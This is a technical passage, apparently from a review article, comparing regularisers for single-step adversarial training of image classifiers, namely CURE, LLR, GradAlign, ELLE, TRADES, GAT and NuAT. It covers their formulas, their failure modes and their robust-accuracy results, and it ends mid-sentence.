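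Their method, curvature regularisation or CURE, does so by penalising the square of the curvature. The full Hessian of a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, so they estimate its effect along one direction z from two gradients a distance h apart:

Hz ≈ [∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)] / h

The finite distance matters for ReLU networks because their logits have no curvature between kinks. The difference between the gradients at two points some distance apart reflects the kinks between those points.

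Averaging ‖Hz‖₂² over random directions would give the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H, and so cover all the curvature. But only a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues are large, and most random directions would miss them. The gradient is a much better guide. The average cosine between it and the direction of greatest curvature was 0.43 in the ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. CURE therefore sets z to the FGSM direction, sign(g), scaled to length one, and minimises

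ℓ(x) + β‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖₂²

where β is the weight of the penalty. FGSM training uses the same direction but rewards a low loss at the far end of the step, however the network achieves it. CURE instead penalises any change in the gradient along the way.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary networks with this objective for 20 epochs, without training on any adversarial examples. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the 18-layer network had 36.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD, and a wider 28-layer network had 41.4%. With adversarial training, the same architectures reached 43.7% and 45.8%, respectively. They also attacked the wider fine-tuned network with SPSA, which estimates a search direction from the network's outputs alone. Its accuracy was 44.5% under SPSA and 41.1% under PGD with 40 or 100 steps. If the network were masking its gradients, one would expect PGD to do less damage than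 SPSA.

Later tests support the conclusion that CURE's robustness was real, but they also show a network trained by a simpler method doing better. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced AutoAttack, re-tested 49 published networks. The robust accuracy of the two CURE networks fell from 36.3% to 33.70% and from 41.4% to 38.50%. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues fell by a similar 3.0 points and the RS-FGSM network of Wong and colleagues by 2.9, whereas eight networks in the table lost more than 30 points. The RS-FGSM network, which also has 18 layers, kept 43.21%, and its training needs no second differentiation.

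Part of that gap came from how the original networks were trained. Qin and colleagues retrained CURE with a better learning-rate schedule and a smooth activation function and got 45.43% under their strongest attack, compared with 37.57% for the published network. The penalty also works well when added to FGSM training. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, the combination scored 47.25% at 8/255 and 25.38% at 16/255. The standard deviation at 16/255 was only 0.29 points, so curvature regularisation, unlike the gradient-size penalty, was reliable at that budget.

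CURE still checks only one direction at one distance. In the earlier one-pixel example, with L(δ) = 1.2 + δ − 0.3 · sin(10δ), the gradient is −2 both at the image and at a distance of 0.63, which is one full period of the sine term. With h = 0.63, CURE's penalty would be zero even though the gradient changes sign in between. Nobody has shown that training produces networks that evade the penalty this way, but the possibility is a reason to search for the worst point instead of choosing a point in advance.

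### The measure γ as a training penalty

LLR does that search, since γ is the largest error that the linear approximation makes anywhere in the ball. To see how γ limits the damage from any perturbation δ in the ball, add and subtract the linear forecast δ·g:

ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) = δ·g + [ ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·g ]

The bracket is at most γ in size, so

| ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) | ≤ | δ·g | + γ(ε, x)

Unlike the CURE analysis, this assumes nothing about the shape of the loss beyond a gradient at x. Qin and colleagues turned the two terms on the right into penalties and minimise the average of

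ℓ(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ| δ_LLR · g |

where δ_LLR is the perturbation at which the linear approximation is worst, and λ and μ are weights. For each image, training proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a starting δ uniformly from the ε-ball.
2. Take a few gradient steps that increase the error | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·g |, returning to the ball after each.
3. Use the final δ in both penalty terms and update the weights.

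The search needs a random start. Up to sign, the gradient of the error with respect to δ is ∇ℓ(x + δ) − g, the same difference between two gradients that CURE penalises. This difference is zero at δ = 0, so a search that started at the original image would never move.

The one-pixel example shows why a network does not benefit from misleading this search. FGSM moves to δ = −1, where the loss is 0.04, so FGSM training would leave that network almost unchanged. The error of the linear approximation, |3δ − 0.3 · sin(10δ)|, grows steadily towards both ends of the interval, where it is 3.16, so a single step of length 1 from almost any random start reaches this maximum. With the weights that Qin and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 (2 on the clean loss, λ = 4 and μ = 3), the objective is about 21. It would be at most 5.4 for a straight loss with the same starting value and an overall slope of 1.

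In a deep network, the search can still fail because it also follows gradients. It then underestimates γ, and the bound holds only for the true γ.

The two penalties overlap more than the formula suggests. Cross-entropy is a curved function of the logits, so it can be nearly linear across the ball only if the logits barely change, and then the gradient is small as well. Qin and colleagues made this precise for a loss that is well described by a quadratic approximation:

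| δ·g | ≤ √( 2γ / p )

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If p is 0.9 and γ is 0.01, the linear forecast can change the loss by at most 0.15. In principle, then, γ suffices on its own. In practice the gradient term helped. Removing it lowered robust accuracy from 51.13% to 49.38% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet.

A reviewer raised a fair question about that term in the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019). The bound has to hold for every δ, so the gradient must be small in all directions, but the objective penalises it only along δ_LLR. The loss may bend most in one direction and rise fastest in another. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later succeeded with ε‖g‖₁, which suggests that penalising the whole gradient can work instead.

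### A test of resistance to masking

Qin and colleagues measured γ in ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Networks trained with one or two PGD steps had a γ of around 10 and 0.0% robust accuracy, while those trained with four or more steps had a γ of around 0.1 and about 46% robust accuracy. They then trained networks to minimise the clean loss plus λγ, without the gradient term, again using one or two steps to search for the worst departure from a straight line. Their strongest attack targets each wrong class in turn, with 200 steps from each of 20 random starts, and succeeds if any attempt does.

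| Training | Steps | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1 | 88.45% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training | 2 | 76.63% | 0.00% |
| LLR | 1 | 93.03% | 1.60% |
| LLR | 2 | 90.46% | 44.50% |

Plots of the loss around one test image were jagged after adversarial training and smooth after LLR, for both numbers of steps. Across the whole test set, the γ values of the two-step LLR network were similar to those of a network trained with 20 PGD steps.

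The network in the one-step row has a smooth loss but is not robust. Its robust accuracy is 1.60%, and its clean accuracy is close to that of ordinary training. Qin and colleagues remark only that any robustness is surprising with one step. The single-step search probably found departures too small for the penalty to have much effect. In this experiment, LLR removed the reward for masking but did not make one gradient step sufficient.

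### Accuracy and training time

For their main CIFAR-10 results, Qin and colleagues trained a wide 40-layer network using several methods, all with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. The weaker attack in the table also uses 200 steps and 20 starts, and always targets the highest-scoring wrong class.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Weaker attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | 84.45% | 47.69% | 45.51% |
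| Adversarial training | 85.27% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

LLR had the highest accuracy only under the strongest attack. Between the weaker attack and the stronger one, accuracy fell 5.5 points for adversarial training and 2.1 for LLR, which Qin and colleagues took as a sign that ordinary adversarial training may mask gradients slightly even with many steps. AutoAttack later measured LLR's accuracy at 52.84%, close to the published 52.81%. Of the 49 networks Croce and Hein tested, this was the only one they did not score below its published figure. They credit the thoroughness of the original test, which used far more computation than theirs.

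Training that network was not low-compute, however, because its search took 15 steps per batch. The speed claim comes from ImageNet at 4/255, where a two-step search was enough. Training a 152-layer network with LLR took 7 hours on 128 of Google's TPU cores, and the network reached 47.0% robust accuracy and 72.7% clean accuracy. Adversarial training took 36 hours and reached 39.7% robust accuracy and 69.2% clean accuracy. Both robust scores come from only the first 1,000 test images, but the seven-point gap is too large to be explained by the small sample.

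The fivefold speedup depends on the baseline, which used 30 PGD steps, and nobody had shown that ImageNet training at this budget needs so many. Andriushchenko and Flammarion later saw no collapse there even with plain FGSM, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues got their 56.12% from three-step adversarial training, on a more modern network. At 16/255, LLR needed ten steps and had no advantage over adversarial training. Its robust accuracy was 6.1%, compared with 6.3% for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was 13 points lower.

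### The price of the search

Andriushchenko and Flammarion objected that, because of the search, LLR takes about as much computation as PGD training. Each search step computes one gradient, as a PGD step does. LLR must also differentiate the input gradient to update the weights, which PGD training does not, so LLR should be slower at an equal number of steps. It saves time only if it needs fewer steps. Penalties of this kind still make training slow on current hardware. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), which uses them to stabilise explanations of a network's predictions, reports training about four times slower than normal.

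They also disputed that LLR needs fewer steps. Their two-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 did not collapse at 8/255. It reached 48.43% with an 18-layer network, while LLR had reached 44.50% with a wider one. Their training moved every pixel by ε/2 in each step, started from the original image, and used the short learning-rate schedule of Wong and colleagues, which can act like early stopping. Qin and colleagues had trained for longer and used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the size of each step. The 0.00% that Qin and colleagues reported for two-step adversarial training therefore resulted from their particular settings rather than a general limit of the method.

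Those two numbers make the comparison look more one-sided than it is. The attacks differed, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion assumed that the stronger attack accounts for only about one point. In the table above, the choice of attack changed the result for adversarial training by 5.5 points. Under the weaker of the two attacks used to evaluate it, two-step LLR scored 46.47%, which narrows the gap to two points. It was also 90.46% accurate on clean images, eight points more than two-step PGD training, and it had been trained without its gradient term. The comparison does show that two-step PGD training with good settings is at least competitive at 8/255. At 16/255, however, two-step PGD training averaged 9.92% with a standard deviation of 14 points, so the case for some form of smoothing remains there.

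*Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) found, on a simple network, that keeping the loss highly linear may be enough to prevent catastrophic overfitting but is not necessary.

Later work has mostly tried to smooth the loss without searching for its worst departure from a straight line. Teymourian and colleagues get a curvature signal with little extra computation, because the backward pass that updates the weights can also return the input gradient at the perturbed image. They compare this gradient with the one from the attack and use the result to adjust the step length, which avoids differentiating a gradient. Others evaluate the penalty at a random point in the ball. Abad Rocamora (2024), in conference slides on a method called ELLE, writes both CURE and LLR in this form. Scores for these versions don't necessarily apply to the originals, since a random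 point can miss the worst departure, which LLR searches for.

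## Can gradients be kept aligned by checking random points?

Checking random points has kept gradients aligned in most published tests, and it is simpler than the search that LLR needs. Two regularisers work this way. GradAlign compares the gradient at the image with the gradient at a random point in the ε-ball, and ELLE compares the loss at two random points with the loss at a point between them. Both have prevented the collapse at budgets where a random start fails. But in principle, the loss can bend sharply along the FGSM direction and still look almost straight at random points.

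### Alignment during a collapse

In these methods, noise serves to measure how smooth the loss is. In symbols, the gradient alignment of Andriushchenko and Flammarion is

E[ cos( ∇ₓℓ(x, y; θ), ∇ₓℓ(x + η, y; θ) ) ]

where η is a uniformly random point in the ε-ball around zero. They tracked it in the run described earlier, in which FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 lost all robustness to PGD around epoch 23. Within that one epoch, alignment on the test images fell from 0.95 to 0.05. After the drop, the gradient at an image was nearly perpendicular to the gradient at a random point in its ball, so it was no longer a useful guide to the rest of the ball.

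The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell at the same time. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that this cosine and gradient alignment were very highly correlated in all their experiments. Alignment is more convenient to measure because it takes only one more gradient computation than FGSM, whereas PGD takes many.

Gradient alignment can fall without a loss of robustness. In ImageNet training at perturbation sizes of 2/255 and 4/255, alignment declined gradually over the epochs and no collapse followed. Robustness fell only when alignment dropped sharply.

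### A single filter that breaks alignment

To find out what a network learns when alignment collapses, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained one small enough to inspect. It has one convolutional layer with four 3 × 3 filters, followed by ReLU units and a linear layer. With FGSM training at 10/255, it collapsed around epoch 6 in the same way as the deep network.

One of the four filters had become a variant of the Laplace filter, a noise-amplifying edge detector that Niu and colleagues later saw in a network of the same kind. The filter kept its direction for the rest of training, but its weights and outgoing weights grew much larger than those of the other three. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set this filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse.

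The mathematics of a single filter shows how amplified noise destroys alignment. The filter w looks at k patches of the image, z₁ to z_k, and the network's output is

f(x) = Σⱼ uⱼ · max(w·zⱼ + b, 0)

plus a constant, where uⱼ is the outgoing weight for patch j. A ReLU unit contributes uⱼw to the gradient at its patch if it is on, and nothing if it is off. Noise can therefore change the gradient only by switching units on or off. If all the outgoing weights have the same size, the cosine between the gradients at the clean and the noisy image is

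n_both / √(n_clean · n_noisy)

where n_clean and n_noisy count the units that are on for each image, and n_both counts those that are on for both.

On clean images, the Laplace filter's output was mostly negative, so most of its units were off. Adding noise switched on nearly half of them. Suppose 20 of 1,000 units are on for the clean image, 500 are on for the noisy one, and 10 are on for both. The cosine is then 10/√(20 × 500) = 0.1. Noise barely changed the other filters' outputs, so most of their units stayed on or off as before.

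Removing the filter restored alignment in the small network, which is strong evidence that the filter caused the collapse there. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not identify particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks, where many layers may contribute. They therefore looked for a penalty that doesn't require knowing which filters are responsible.

### Why training starts well

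A second lemma by Andriushchenko and Flammarion helps to explain why FGSM training usually works for a while before it collapses. In a one-layer network with random initial weights, zero biases, and very many filters and image patches, gradient alignment is at least 0.5 for any budget, and close to 1 when the budget is small compared with the pixel values.

The bound of 0.5 follows from symmetry. Random noise is as likely to raise a unit's input as to lower it, so a unit that is on for the clean image stays on at least half the time. With random weights, units are also equally likely to be on for the clean and the noisy image. The cosine then equals the share of units that stay on, which is at least one half. Small noise switches off only the few units close to their threshold, so alignment is usually much higher than the bound.

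The lemma assumes random image patches and covers only a single layer, but the 18-layer network also had high alignment before training (0.85), which fell to 0.04 after the collapse. FGSM training therefore starts with a fairly reliable gradient. The lemma cannot be used to predict when training will make the gradient unreliable, because it assumes random weights, and the weights stop being random as soon as the network starts to learn.

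### The GradAlign penalty

GradAlign adds misalignment to the loss on FGSM examples:

ℓ(x + δ_FGSM, y; θ) + λ · [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓℓ(x, y; θ), ∇ₓℓ(x + η, y; θ) ) ]

Here η is a fresh random point in the ε-ball and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The network trains on the FGSM example, and the noisy image appears only in the penalty.

The cosine depends only on the directions of the two gradients, so doubling the loss everywhere would leave the penalty unchanged. This suits FGSM, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry. A network also can't lower the penalty just by shrinking its gradients, which would lower CURE's penalty or a penalty on gradient size. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think this is the main reason GradAlign did better than those two penalties when they added each one to FGSM training at 16/255.

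The penalty depends on input gradients, so updating the weights requires double backpropagation, as in LLR and CURE. Training with GradAlign took about three times as long as FGSM training.

The table shows accuracy under PGD-50-10, averaged over five seeds without early stopping.

| Dataset and budget | FGSM | FGSM with GradAlign | Two-step PGD | Two-step PGD with GradAlign | Ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
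| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.02% | 47.58% | 48.43% | 47.76% | 50.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 0.00% | 28.88% | 9.92% | 29.80% | 33.24% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 0.04% | 42.08% | 47.28% | 47.02% | 52.08% |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 0.00% | 24.04% | 14.30% | 31.26% | 38.32% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse at every tested budget up to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and 12/255 on SVHN. It brought no benefit where training was already stable. It slightly lowered the accuracy of two-step PGD training at 8/255, and on ImageNet at 4/255 it scored 30.5% against 30.6% for plain FGSM. It also did not make one-step training as good as ten-step training, particularly on SVHN, where the gap at 12/255 was 14 points. GradAlign's 24.04% there is not much robustness, since a network that always predicts the most common digit would score 18.5%.

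Gradient masking is unlikely to explain these scores. Under AutoAttack, GradAlign kept 44.54% accuracy at 8/255 and 20.56% at 16/255, and its accuracy at 8/255 fell about as much as RS-FGSM's did.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also trained at 24/255 and 32/255 to test whether the collapse would appear at larger budgets. They saw no sign of it. Robust accuracy was 17.07% at 24/255 and 12.93% at 32/255, above the 10% that a constant prediction scores on CIFAR-10. But accuracy on clean images was only 23.07% at 32/255, and they regarded the test as a check on the method and saw no practical use for such a network.

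### Trouble with tuning

Later experiments found GradAlign harder to tune at a larger perturbation size. In *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained it on CIFAR-10 at 26/255 with seven values of λ between 0.25 and 16. Only λ = 1 avoided both catastrophic overfitting and a network that gives the same answer for every image. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found λ fairly easy to choose at 16/255, where any value from 0.25 to 4 gave at least 26% robust accuracy.

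The cosine ignores gradient size, which helps GradAlign in ordinary training but makes it unreliable when the gradients almost vanish, as they did in the constant networks. A constant function is perfectly linear, so its misalignment should be zero. But its gradient is also zero, and the cosine between two zero vectors is undefined. In a nearly constant network, tiny irregularities determine the direction of each gradient. With λ = 8, Abad Rocamora and colleagues saw misalignment climb to 1 as the network became constant.

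They also reported failures at ordinary budgets. On SVHN at 8/255, GradAlign averaged 27.92% accuracy under AutoAttack over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 19.63 points, which is consistent with two runs near 42% and one at zero. On CIFAR-100 at 10/255, it scored 0.00%. These results are probably due as much to the settings as to the method, because de Jorge and colleagues had trained GradAlign on both datasets without a collapse, although they had also found it hard to tune.

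### Three loss values instead of two gradients

Abad Rocamora and colleagues wanted a measure of linearity that would not involve gradients at all. A function is linear in the ball if its value at any point on a line between two others is the weighted average of the values at the ends. Their method, ELLE (efficient local linearity enforcement), tests this at random. For each image, training proceeds as follows:

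1. Compute the FGSM example.
2. Draw two points x_a and x_b uniformly from the ε-ball, and a fraction r between 0 and 1.
3. Mix them into a third point, x_c = (1 − r)x_a + r·x_b.
4. Compute the gap between the actual and the interpolated loss: ℓ(x_c) − (1 − r)ℓ(x_a) − r·ℓ(x_b).
5. Update the weights on the FGSM loss plus λ times the squared gap.

A linear loss has the form ℓ(x) = a + g·x, with a and g constant. The loss at the mixed point is a + (1 − r)g·x_a + r·g·x_b. Since the weights 1 − r and r add to one, this equals (1 − r)ℓ(x_a) + r·ℓ(x_b), so the gap is zero.

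To see what happens when the loss bends, let v = x_a − x_b, so that x_a = x_c + rv and x_b = x_c − (1 − r)v. Expand the loss around x_c. The first-order terms contribute (1 − r)r·g·v from one end and −r(1 − r)·g·v from the other, so they cancel. The second-order terms do not, and the gap is approximately

−½ · r(1 − r) · vᵀHv

where H is the Hessian at x_c. The gap therefore measures the curvature along the line between the two points. It has the opposite sign to the curvature, but squaring it penalises upward and downward bends equally. The factor r(1 − r) is largest when the third point is halfway between the others and vanishes at the ends.

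The expansion requires a smooth loss, but the gap can be computed for any function. In a ReLU network, the gap reflects the kinks between the two points, much as CURE's finite difference does.

ELLE gets this information about second derivatives from three ordinary loss values, so updating the weights takes one normal backward pass. On CIFAR-10, training took 5.06 minutes with FGSM, 6.29 with ELLE and 15.89 with GradAlign. ELLE's drawback is its memory use, because the network has to process three additional images for every training image, while GradAlign needs only one.

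A variant, ELLE-A, starts the penalty weight λ at zero and raises it to its maximum whenever the squared gap is more than two standard deviations above its average so far. Otherwise, λ decays a little at each step. Abad Rocamora and colleagues introduced this after noticing that in the first 15 epochs, before FGSM training collapsed, ELLE kept the gap at about a tenth of its size under FGSM training. The constant penalty was evidently stricter than necessary. At 8/255, ELLE-A raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 42.78% to 44.32%.

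### Large budgets and long schedules

The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 for an 18-layer network trained for 30 epochs, averaged over three seeds.

| Budget | ELLE | ELLE-A | GradAlign | N-FGSM | N-FGSM with ELLE-A | Ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 42.78% | 44.32% | 44.66% | 44.81% | 45.05% | 46.95% |
| 16/255 | 18.28% | 18.03% | 17.46% | 20.59% | 20.48% | 24.77% |
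| 22/255 | 13.82% | 13.58% | 9.96% | 11.39% | 14.15% | 16.26% |
| 26/255 | 11.71% | 12.25% | 10.00% | 10.96% | 12.03% | 14.42% |

ELLE did not collapse at any budget, but N-FGSM was more robust at budgets up to 16/255 and needed no penalty. At 26/255, ELLE's robust accuracy of 11.71% is less than two points above that of always predicting the same class, so avoiding collapse has little benefit there. Adding ELLE-A to N-FGSM at that budget raised robust accuracy by one point but lowered clean accuracy by eleven, from 37.73% to 26.77%.

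Adding ELLE-A to N-FGSM was more useful where N-FGSM was failing. With a wider, 28-layer network at 26/255, ELLE-A raised N-FGSM's robust accuracy from 3.31% to 12.22% and also raised clean accuracy. On SVHN at 12/255, it raised robust accuracy from 21.18% to 26.35%. On ImageNet at 8/255, the gain was smaller, from 13.32% to 14.58% under PGD-50-10, and clean accuracy fell by five points.

Longer training gave ELLE a clearer advantage. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the wider network for 200 epochs and measured accuracy under 20-step PGD:

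| Budget | N-FGSM | ELLE |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 41.86% | 39.41% |
| 16/255 | 13.75% | 18.82% |
| 26/255 | 0.00% | 14.25% |

When the 18-layer network was trained for 1,000 epochs at 18/255, 22/255 and 26/255, N-FGSM repeatedly lost its robustness and regained it within a few epochs. ELLE showed only the slow decline of robust overfitting.

Whether GradAlign collapsed during long training depended on the learning-rate schedule. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse in runs of up to 200 epochs at 8/255. Abad Rocamora and colleagues saw none at 18/255 when the learning rate dropped in two steps over 200 epochs. With a different 200-epoch schedule and the default λ, GradAlign collapsed at several perturbation budgets, including 8/255.

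ELLE's λ needs tuning too. In a sweep on CIFAR-10 at budgets up to 26/255, ELLE still collapsed with λ at 100 or 1,000, while λ = 100,000 lowered accuracy at small budgets. Abad Rocamora and colleagues recommend values between 4,000 and 20,000. Teymourian and colleagues used λ = 1,000 on every dataset because larger values can make the weights overflow. They nevertheless list ELLE among the few earlier methods that stayed robust on their harder medical images, though these methods needed substantially more computation or memory than SORA.

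### A bend that random points miss

Random points are a poor way to detect curvature along the FGSM direction, because random pixel changes mostly cancel along it instead of adding up as FGSM's do. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 pixel values, uniform noise typically moves the image only 1/√(3 × 3,072) = 1/96 as far in that direction as FGSM does. The error of a linear approximation grows with the square of the distance, so the error from this curvature is typically thousands of times smaller at a random point than at the FGSM point.

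The made-up image from the discussion of curvature shows how much this can hide. The linear model predicted that an FGSM step of 8/255 would raise its loss from 1.0 to 1.8, but the loss fell to 0.2. Suppose that all gradient entries have the same size and that the loss bends only along the FGSM direction. Distances are in units of 1/255:

- **At the FGSM point:** The image has moved 8 units along the bend, and the linear approximation is wrong by 1.6. LLR's search would find this point, because the error grows steadily towards it.
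- **GradAlign:** A random point has typically moved 0.08 units along the bend. The slope there differs from 0.1 by about 0.004, so the gradient is about 4% longer or shorter but has the same direction. The cosine is 1 and the penalty is zero.
- **ELLE:** The average gap is about 0.00006. Even with λ = 5,000, the penalty adds less than 0.0001 to the training loss.

FGSM would fail completely on this image, and neither penalty would detect the problem. ELLE can also miss curvature because upward curvature in some directions can cancel downward curvature in others along the line between its two points. GradAlign avoids this cancellation because it compares whole gradients.

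When real networks collapse, their loss does not seem to become curved only in adversarial directions. Teymourian and colleagues compared GradAlign's cosine, which uses random points, with the cosine between the gradients before and after the attack step. GradAlign's cosine was higher during most of training, as expected if the loss is more curved in adversarial directions than in random ones. At the collapse, the difference disappeared, and the loss was highly curved in almost every direction. In the run they examined most closely, gradient alignment started to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated, while ELLE's measure changed later.

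The small network suggests why the damage is so widespread. A filter that amplifies fine-grained noise responds to nearly any random perturbation, so checking random points will usually reveal the bends it causes.

Direct comparisons also found little benefit from choosing the points more carefully. Andriushchenko and Flammarion replaced GradAlign's random point with the FGSM point and got similar results. Abad Rocamora and colleagues searched for the fraction r that maximized ELLE's gap. During an FGSM run that collapsed, this maximum differed from the gap at a random r only by a constant factor. But they searched only the line between two random points, so they could not have found a bend elsewhere in the ball.

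They also tried replacing one of ELLE's random points with the FGSM example, which saves memory. This version also prevented the collapse, but they constructed a function of two pixels whose nonlinearity it misses. The function consists of two flat pieces joined along a crease through the FGSM point. Every line from a random point to the FGSM point stays on one piece, so the gap is always zero. Missing the nonlinearity is harmless in this case because the FGSM point is the true maximum.

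The choice of direction matters more when the penalty has to produce robustness without adversarial examples. GradAlign on its own did not significantly improve robustness. ELLE reached 5.07% on SVHN at 12/255 without FGSM examples, compared with 32.17% when it trained on them. A steep linear loss satisfies both penalties perfectly but is still easy to attack. CURE can train a fairly robust network without adversarial examples, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that using the FGSM direction in its penalty helps when it is trained this way. GradAlign and ELLE rely on FGSM examples for robustness and use random points only to keep those examples informative.

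## When does smoothing the classifier's outputs hide the gradient instead of exposing it?

Smoothing a classifier's outputs hides the gradient when the network can lower the penalty by flattening its outputs near the training images without moving the decision boundary (the surface where the predicted class changes) farther from them. GradAlign and ELLE penalise a loss that bends. Output smoothing penalises differences between the outputs at two points, usually an image and a perturbed copy, so it also discourages a loss that is straight but steep. Some output-smoothing methods have held up under strong attacks, but others scored well only until better attacks cut their robust accuracy to almost nothing.

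### TRADES and its tiny noise

TRADES, which Backward Smoothing builds on, is the best-known method of this kind. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divided a network's errors under attack into two groups. Some images it misclassifies without any attack. Others it classifies correctly, but they lie within ε of the decision boundary. TRADES has one term for each group and minimises

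E[ ℓ(x, y) + β · maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ]

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists are identical and grows as they differ more. The second term only penalizes changes in these probabilities within the ball, without using the correct label.

Raising the weight β trades accuracy on clean inputs for accuracy under attack. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which inputs lie on a line and the correct class alternates every ε. A classifier that is right on every clean input is wrong on every input under attack, while one that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time in both cases. On CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased an 18-layer network's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered its clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%.

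The attack inside TRADES cannot start at the image itself. The gradient of the divergence with respect to the logits at x + δ is

p(x + δ) − p(x)

At δ = 0 the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed inputs are identical, so this gradient is zero and a step along its sign leaves the input unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore first add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. This noise in TRADES only moves the attack off a point where the gradient is zero for every network, whereas the random step in R+FGSM was meant to escape a misleading gradient produced by training.

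The noise still influences where the attack goes. For small δ, the divergence is approximately ½ δᵀFδ, where the matrix F describes how quickly the probabilities change in each direction. The gradient after noise η is therefore Fη. Taking the sign removes the effect of the noise's size but not of its direction. Further steps strengthen the directions in which the outputs change fastest, so ten steps improve on the rough answer that one step gives. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' results, in which TRADES networks became more robust with more attack steps.

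With β = 6, a wide 34-layer TRADES network reached 56.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. AutoAttack later reduced the TRADES network's accuracy to 53.18%, so most of its measured robustness was real.

### Output penalties for a single step

Vivek, Baburaj and Babu brought output smoothing to single-step training in 2019. Their regulariser compares the logits z at two attacked points:

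λ‖z(x_FGSM) − z(x_R+FGSM)‖₂²

Tramèr and colleagues had exposed masking by showing that adding a random step changes what a single-step attack finds. The regulariser builds on that test by penalising the difference between the network's responses to the attack with and without the random step, which tends to be large when the network is masked. Vivek and Babu extended the approach in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020).

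Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, compared the attacked image with the clean one instead, which saves an attack. Their guided adversarial training, GAT, also puts the output difference into the attack. For each image, it does the following:

1. Raise or lower every pixel value at random by α, which is ε/2 on CIFAR-10.
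2. Take a step of ε along the sign of the gradient of ℓ(x + δ, y) + λ‖p(x + δ) − p(x)‖₂², and clip the result to the ε-ball.
3. Update the weights on ℓ(x, y) + λ‖p(x + δ) − p(x)‖₂².

The gradient of the squared term is 2 Σⱼ (pⱼ(x + δ) − pⱼ(x)) ∇pⱼ(x + δ). Each class's gradient is weighted by how much the noise has already changed that class's probability, so the step continues that change. This gradient is zero at the clean image, as in TRADES, but the cross-entropy term still provides a direction.

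In step 3 the correct label applies only to the clean image, so all of GAT's robustness must come from the penalty. Sriramanan and colleagues justify the penalty by showing that a bound on the output difference limits how fast the outputs can change inside the ball. But their bound requires the largest difference over all adversarial examples in the ball, and training measures the difference only at the point found by a single step. If that step is misleading, the penalty can be small even when the largest difference is large.

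In the GAT paper's own tests, smoothing may have hidden the gradient slightly. An 18-layer GAT network scored 53.08% under 500-step PGD and 47.30% under AutoAttack, a drop of 5.8 points, compared with 2.9 for RS-FGSM, 2.1 for the 2019 regulariser and 2.4 for PGD training. GAT still had the highest AutoAttack score of the four, so its robustness is real, but plain PGD overstates it by more than it does for the other three methods.

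A related method treats the batch as a whole. In nuclear-norm adversarial training, NuAT, Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Efficient and Effective Adversarial Training*, stack the output differences into a matrix D, with one row per image and one column per class. As Teymourian and colleagues write it, the training loss is

ℓ(x, y) + λ‖D‖₊, with ‖D‖₊ = σ₁ + σ₂ + …

where the σ are the singular values of D, which measure how strongly the rows extend in each of several perpendicular directions. Suppose that two images' outputs each change by a distance of 1. If both change in the same way, D has a single singular value of 1.41. If they change in perpendicular ways, it has two singular values of 1 and the penalty is 2, although the sum of squared changes is the same. The penalty is thus higher when the attack alters different images in different ways.

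The usual weight of λ = 4 works only for about ten classes, perhaps because more classes allow more ways to differ. Training collapsed on datasets with more classes, so Teymourian and colleagues had to lower the weight to 1.

GAT and NuAT both depend on the attack staying informative. De Jorge and colleagues found that, with their default noise, both methods suffer catastrophic overfitting at larger perturbations. NuAT's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 71.1% at 10/255 and then rose to 80.1% at 16/255. The rise is a bad sign because a network that defends against larger perturbations should lose clean accuracy. When they added the GAT and NuAT penalties to N-FGSM, they saw no collapse and usually better robustness than with N-FGSM alone. NuAT's clean accuracy then fell steadily, to 52.8% at 16/255.

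### Smooth outputs with a nearby boundary

A two-class network shows how outputs can become smoother without becoming more robust. Let the margin m(x) be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other class. The network errs when m is negative, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

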